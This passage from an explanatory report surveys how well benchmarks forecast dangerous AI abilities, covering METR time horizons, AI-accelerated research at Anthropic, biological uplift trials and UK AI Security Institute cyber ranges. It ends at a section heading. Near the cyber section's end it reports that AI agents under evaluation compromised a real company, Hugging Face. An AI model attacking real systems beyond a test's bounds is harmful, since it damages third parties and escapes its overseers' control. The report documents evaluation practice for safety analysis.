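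METR has also struggled to keep its tests hard enough. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and several recent models had no published result at the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's results on a wider set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than those in the old set.

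### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra described a missed forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). On January 14, 2026, the model with the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster pace and predicted 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours.

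On February 20, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. This was half of Cotra's figure for December, with ten months remaining. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra had raised the guess for December to more than 100 hours.

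Cotra used a good data series and adjusted for a possible acceleration, but the forecast still held for less than two months. The measurement was also imprecise. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a thirteenfold increase. A developer could not have told from that estimate whether the trend had broken, and would have done better to look at which tasks the model had solved.

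### Faster progress at Anthropic

The prediction that progress would slow did not come true in 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on tasks with a clear definition of success about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

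The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully verify the conclusion.

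METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic would use and had fitted the company's past scores perfectly would therefore still have underestimated its progress.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimates from this finding that AI must be speeding up researchers' own work by about ten times, though the figure is very uncertain. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the rate of progress to double. Researchers' own work has to speed up even more, because experiments also need compute and good ideas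 get harder to find. If better models keep speeding up research, any forecast that extends the past trend in a straight line will put dangerous abilities too late.

The change looked like a single jump or a steeper trend, depending on which models people could see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models fill in the gaps, and the full set of points follows a steeper line. The early scaling curves had similar gaps, but here only the developer had the missing points.

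The speedup surprised several experts. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic itself had trouble determining whether it had reached the threshold in its safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company's public report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

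METR then concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it did not publish its judgment about the threshold until November 5, almost four months after July 15.

### From floor to near ceiling

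Scores on single benchmarks have risen faster than the indices. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1 percent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup in November. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

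More compute alone is unlikely to explain such changes. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about threefold in eight months. To take a model from 1 to 79 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in that time, every doubling of compute would have to multiply the odds of success by about 46. The multiplier would be about 12 for FrontierMath, compared with only four in the made-up example at the start.

These benchmarks are an unrepresentative sample of abilities. Their designers choose problems that current models fail, which partly explains the near-zero scores at launch, and developers then have a public target to work towards. Even so, anyone who took ARC-AGI-3's launch score as a sign that the ability was years away would have been wrong by November, and early scores on tests for dangerous abilities also tend to be zero.

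### Where the gains carry over

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and most of the measured acceleration is in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their training on that kind of setup, although Epoch AI also had too little early data to be sure whether progress had accelerated.

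Models have done worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index. None met the standard the organization expects of employees.

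In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own research, at 80 percent reliability. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over, but a weaker reason to discount the speed of change. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a given ability by about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

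Reinforcement learning seems more likely to cause a sudden gain in a dangerous ability when a program can check the result. A developer can automatically reward a model for breaking into a test network, but checking a plan for a biological attack requires laboratory work. However, training on tasks that a program can check may also improve other abilities. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for mathematics, coding and logic, and found that it also did very well on graduate-level biology problems.

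## Biological risk assessments across model generations

Developers test separately for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a good score on graduate-level biology problems does not show that it could. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each warned in a system card that a coming model might reach a biological capability threshold. Within five months, both had introduced stronger safeguards.

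OpenAI and Anthropic use similar thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy biological or chemical weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs "ASL-3" safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block harmful answers) and better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

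### What each kind of test can show

Knowledge tests take the fewest resources to run. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports results on 33 questions written by biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte. The company set its threshold for concern at matching or beating experts on more than 80 percent of the questions. A high score shows that a model has information experts have, but not whether a novice would know what to ask or could use the answer.

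Troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work because many of their questions are about how to fix a failed experiment. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which combines text with images and was developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Its strictest format requires selecting every true statement and no false ones, and experts average 22.1 percent on it.

Comparisons between models and experts can be fragile. OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and their median score was 42 percent. It had earlier reported a score of 43 percent for its o3 model with web browsing, but that score fell after OpenAI did more to remove contamination, which occurs when a model can look up the answers.

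Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

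The result is very imprecise. Each average had a margin of 13 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The upper threshold also could not have been reached, since even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet group's.

Few developers run human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although OpenAI had earlier randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from either the internet or GPT-4o.

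### From warning to action in 2025

OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Low" for biological threats. On February 25, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave a "Medium" rating to deep research, a tool that investigates questions online, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The card described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and predicted that they would cross that threshold "in the near future". In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach the "High" rating.

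ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* dates the rating to July 17, 142 days after the first warning.

*ChatGPT Agent*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that the agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released o3 in April without the High safeguards. It explained that recent improvements might each look minor but that several together could carry a model across the threshold. If o3 was already close enough to justify the High rating, the February warning came only seven weeks before the first model that needed those safeguards.

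Anthropic moved faster from warning to safeguards. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, reported that the model gave novices some uplift, but that no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Anthropic still saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. After the launch, it decided to apply those safeguards to its most advanced upcoming model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with them on May 22, 87 days after the warning.

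Anthropic said it had already made significant progress on these safeguards when it issued the warning, so the whole response took longer than 87 days. Three months would be very little time to build them from nothing. The response was also incomplete, because the company still considered itself vulnerable to theft by nation-states, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

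### Safeguards without proof

Neither company had shown that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5's reasoning model the following month. A year later, OpenAI still treated its new models GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High in biology.

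Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and it was still investigating when it released the model. Anthropic observes that assessments take longer as models get closer to a threshold. A developer that waits for a firm answer may therefore use up its lead time on the assessment. Anthropic's policy avoided this problem by letting the company apply a higher standard before it was sure the model needed it. It could remove or adjust the protections later if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

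The 87 and 142 days therefore measure the time from a warning to a precaution. They are not strictly lead times, because nobody knows whether or when the ability arrived.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on that question comes from a randomized trial that began a month after Opus 4's release. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

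Access to the models did not measurably increase completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction, and the range for the ratio of completion rates with AI to those without it was 0.24 to 2.62.

Counting only complete successes hid some progress, much as exact-match scoring does in arithmetic. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the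 results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

The participants' experience helps explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. In the hardest planning work, the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial suggests the safeguards of 2025 came before they were needed, at least against novices working alone. It is weaker evidence about people with more skill. The outside experts who tried ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

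The trial was much too slow to provide early warning. Its results appeared on February 18, 2026, almost nine months after Opus 4's release, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Developers can use trials like this to help interpret their quicker tests, but not to decide whether to release a model they have just trained.

### How much notice the scores gave

The events of 2025 seem to support the view that gradual progress provides advance warning, though the companies' predictions were partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI's ratings rose from Low to Medium to High without skipping a level, and both companies' predictions that they would soon need stronger safeguards came true within months. But each company decided for itself, without proof, that it needed those safeguards.

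The scores behind the decisions were less orderly. The table gives results from Anthropic for three models released within three months of each other.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Above 2.8 times | 1.53 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Questions on creative biology | None set | 41% | 37% | 45% |

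Uplift rose by about two-thirds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, while the number of questions answered better than experts fell by one. A developer relying on the 33 questions would have seen no sign of improvement. The trial groups were small and Anthropic considers the grading of the questions unreliable, so the contrast could be partly noise. The uplift figure for 3.7 Sonnet was also revised because Deloitte had changed its grading rubric since the previous trial.

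The VCT had stopped being useful as a warning even earlier. Anthropic set the level of concern at the experts' average score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already exceeded it, although the company judged that model to be well short of the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic called the test saturated, even though Claude Mythos 5.1 scored only 58 percent in September 2026. The problem was that outscoring experts on the test did not correspond to any known level of danger.

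The record better fits the view that models passed the cutoffs on proxy tests before anyone knew how those tests related to real harm. Rising scores prompted two companies to prepare, which was valuable, but no one could tell from the scores whether the preparation was early, late or unnecessary. More than 15 months after Opus 4's release, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the threshold for helping people who have basic training.

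Slow growth can even make an important threshold easier to miss. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing its creative biology questions. If testers compare each model only with the one before it, they may never see a difference large enough to act on.

### A second threshold and restricted access

In 2026, Anthropic shifted its attention to a higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February also put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

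In June, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, and to a small group of users as Mythos 5.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could be useful for both research and weapons. Biomedical organizations can apply for the less restricted Mythos through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

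Automated tests contributed less to these decisions than they had in 2025. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 81 and 87 percent on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 80 percent mark on both. But Opus 4 had already scored 83 percent on the first task in 2025, in the best of five attempts. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 switched places. The company also plans to drop a DNA design test because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work.

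The assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied more on people. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating among biologists was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this much, a small panel could easily miss a moderate improvement in the model.

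A planning exercise gave more worrying results. Five biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

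Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, mainly because testers had observed weaknesses such as a shortage of original ideas, overoptimistic plans and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Most of the testers had used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and the company suspects that these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. The released model may therefore be somewhat more capable than the assessment implies.

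Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again found the model below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one result that a forecaster could track from model to model. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their 16-hour submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with the less capable Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have led to a different one. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

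## Cyber capability assessments across model generations

Testers can give every new model the same cyber exercises because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models this way since 2023, so its results show how much warning testers got of each generation's abilities from testing the one before.

### Four kinds of test

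In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The lowest suits technical people with little security training, the apprentice level suits people with one to three years' experience, and the expert level usually requires more than ten years.

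The institute also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates a time horizon as METR does for software. Its main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack without help. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

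Some testers ask models to break into real products instead. The security company Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Success is strong evidence of real ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the product may have no exploitable flaw.

### Beginner and expert tasks

In late 2023, the best models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9 percent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By October 2025 they succeeded 50 percent of the time. No model could do any expert task until April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73 percent success rate on expert tasks for Anthropic's model.

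Success on easier tasks was a precursor here, because models could do some apprentice tasks more than a year before they could do any expert ones. Progress on expert tasks was much faster, going from the first success to a 73 percent success rate in 12 months.

Some of that rise comes from larger token budgets. The AI Security Institute gave older models 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but gave Mythos Preview up to 50 million on the harder tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the institute and Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones did. According to the study, a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, so a team testing on a small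 budget could record as safe a model that had already crossed a threshold.

### A doubling time that kept shrinking

In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends.

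The February estimate fit past models closely, but that fit was evidently little help in predicting the next two. Leaving out any single model had moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that an independent series from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also showed an acceleration, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

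Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take about five doublings, or roughly 39 months at the original rate and 23 months at the revised one. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison overstates the forecasting error, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time and six tasks are a small sample. But a forecaster who started from a horizon four times as long and used the faster rate would still have expected to wait more than a year.

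### Steps completed and attacks finished

Each run on a cyber range produces two scores, the number of steps the model completed and whether it finished the attack. This makes ranges a good test of the claim that all-or-nothing scoring creates apparent jumps. In the arithmetic examples, researchers found the smooth metric after seeing the jump. Ranges avoid this weakness because the institute was counting steps before any model finished one.

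The table covers three models on The Last Ones. The figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from the institute's comparison with an open model that stalled at about step 11. The last column is calculated as if every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first step the model failed. If the chance of passing a step is p, the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p³², and the chance of finishing is p³².

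| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Finished runs | Expected share of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | None | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |

The ability appeared suddenly in April when measured by finished attacks, but Mythos Preview's step count continued an existing rise. A straight line through the two earlier models would have predicted about 20 steps. This is good evidence for the critics of emergence. A safety team that looked only at finished runs would have recorded the ability as absent in February, while one that counted steps could have calculated that a finished run was already fairly likely.

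The formula's forecasts were somewhat too high, though ten runs are too few to be sure. One likely reason is that some steps are harder than others. The open model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, so a forecast based on its early progress would have greatly overestimated its chance of finishing. The institute also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks a particular hacking skill or just loses track of a long task.

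Even with the better metric, forecasters had little lead time. Opus 4.6 came only about two months before Mythos Preview, and a forecaster who started with Opus 4.5 would have had between four and five months.

Mythos Preview at first failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so the test did not measure its ability to attack the equipment. In May, the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

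All-or-nothing scores can rise gradually if a test has enough separate scenarios, as on multiple-choice exams. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, for example, counts only fully completed attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores of 0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29 percent for Mythos Preview and 37 percent for Mythos 5.

### Ratings and restricted access

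OpenAI also warned of its first "High" cyber rating in advance. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it rated the model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It repeated the forecast for the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on February 5, 2026, less than three months after the first warning, and Fortune (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. As with biology, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

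The next rating, "Critical", came with less notice. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, as High. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, less than seven months after the first High model.

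The August warning came from tests of Astra itself over the previous few days, so the model already existed. The warning still came before the release, and OpenAI responded by delaying parts of the model's development, pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and limiting the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. By the company's own measure, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks were enough partly because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February.

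Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the company considered the model too powerful for general release.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by the trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but not until around November.

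Restricting one model helps only until someone publishes another like it. In July, the institute found that the best open models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by August a small set of closed models were no longer the only ones that could break into weakly defended company networks without human help, four months after Mythos Preview first did so on a cyber range. Network defenders can therefore use closed models' results as a precursor to open models' capabilities, without relying on any formula.

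### Two models on six tests

Testers compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra using several measures with very different scales. The first five rows of the table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last row comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route for the attacker to find.

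| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacks on networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Real products (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 38% |
| Complete attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, finished runs | 0% | 100% |

A tester who had only the short network tasks would have seen a gain of 6 points, because those tasks were too easy to separate the models. Zero Energy alone would have suggested that an ability had appeared suddenly, but it covers a single network, so a moderate improvement could take a model from always failing to always succeeding. The institute adds that Sol might have finished with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

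Sol's results on real products would not have shown what models would soon be able to solve. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The order in which models become able to solve problems is much less clear here than on the institute's exercises, where models solved apprentice tasks well before expert ones.

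### Tests outgrown within months

In the spring of 2026, the institute's exercises became too easy to distinguish the best models from each other. Without a limit on tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often, even though the longest task is 12 hours, that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task to make models comparable over time, accepting that this understates what they can do. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but judging whether a model has crossed a threshold requires knowing how it performs without the limit.

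Saturation also confused the public argument about Mythos. Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched it on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that this was because scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, and because some of the results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer tests such as ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws, showed a large gap between the two models.

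In June, Epoch AI described ExploitBench as unsaturated, but by September 1 Astra had scored 100 percent on it. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 39 percent on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a post by the technology company noze. The drop suggests that the perfect score overstated Astra's ability, although the newer flaws may have been harder.

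Evaluators can hardly build tests fast enough. The Zero Energy range took the institute five months to build, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, models' time horizons would more than double in that time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Because models solved it on its first use, there were no earlier partial scores from which to forecast the result.

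Commercial testers had the same experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, had dismissed the public benchmarks by late 2025, after his company's agents beat all of them within four weeks. US agencies, meanwhile, had until August 1 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

Cost and speed can still distinguish between models that always succeed. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results show that attacks are getting cheaper, but evaluators can collect such figures only after a model can do the task.

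### Practice networks and defended ones

The strongest reason to discount these results is that no people were defending the networks. The Last Ones has no security team, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic controls but nobody monitoring it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that the range is smaller than most company networks and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not show what the public could do with the released model.

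Models may be weak at stealth. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of more realistic ranges published in June, found that models left warning signs when they faced defenses and that their results varied greatly from run to run. In Irregular's comparison, Astra outperformed Sol on every other kind of test but was no better at avoiding detection.

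The flaws that models have found in real software are the best evidence of their cyber capabilities. While attempting FrontierCyber, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a current mobile device. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 organizations. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times that level in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived.

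Those counts are weaker evidence of a jump in ability than they appear. Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the increase may come from people searching harder. Earlier models could probably have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain.

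Testers also disagree about how far the ability extends. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts reported that it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the institute considers its Zero Energy results to support the Critical rating. These findings can all be correct because the targets differed, but a threshold that depends on the word "hardened" leaves much to the tester's judgment.

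AI agents have already compromised at least one real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym during an earlier OpenAI evaluation that did not involve Astra. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but developers routinely switch such safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

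## Whether a dangerous threshold can be crossed without a measurable precursor

On the cyber ranges, the number of steps models completed rose before any model finished an attack. But someone who completes nine of the ten steps in making a virus has no virus. If harm depends on completing every step, the danger is all-or-nothing, even if scoring the steps separately gives a smoother graph.

Snell and colleagues object to the 2023 "mirage" paper because, in many settings that matter to policymakers, the metric of main interest "may be fundamentally discontinuous". They also found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer, so using a smooth metric may not remove the jumps.

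Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a long chain of reasoning to a row of coins that must all land heads, because one wrong step can ruin the rest. As each coin becomes more likely to land heads, the chance that they all do stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Barak concludes that someone who could forecast a model's loss exactly might still be unable to predict which tasks it will solve, beyond those that a model with a tenth of the compute can already solve. Developers currently increase compute tenfold in about 17 months.

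### A task with ten steps

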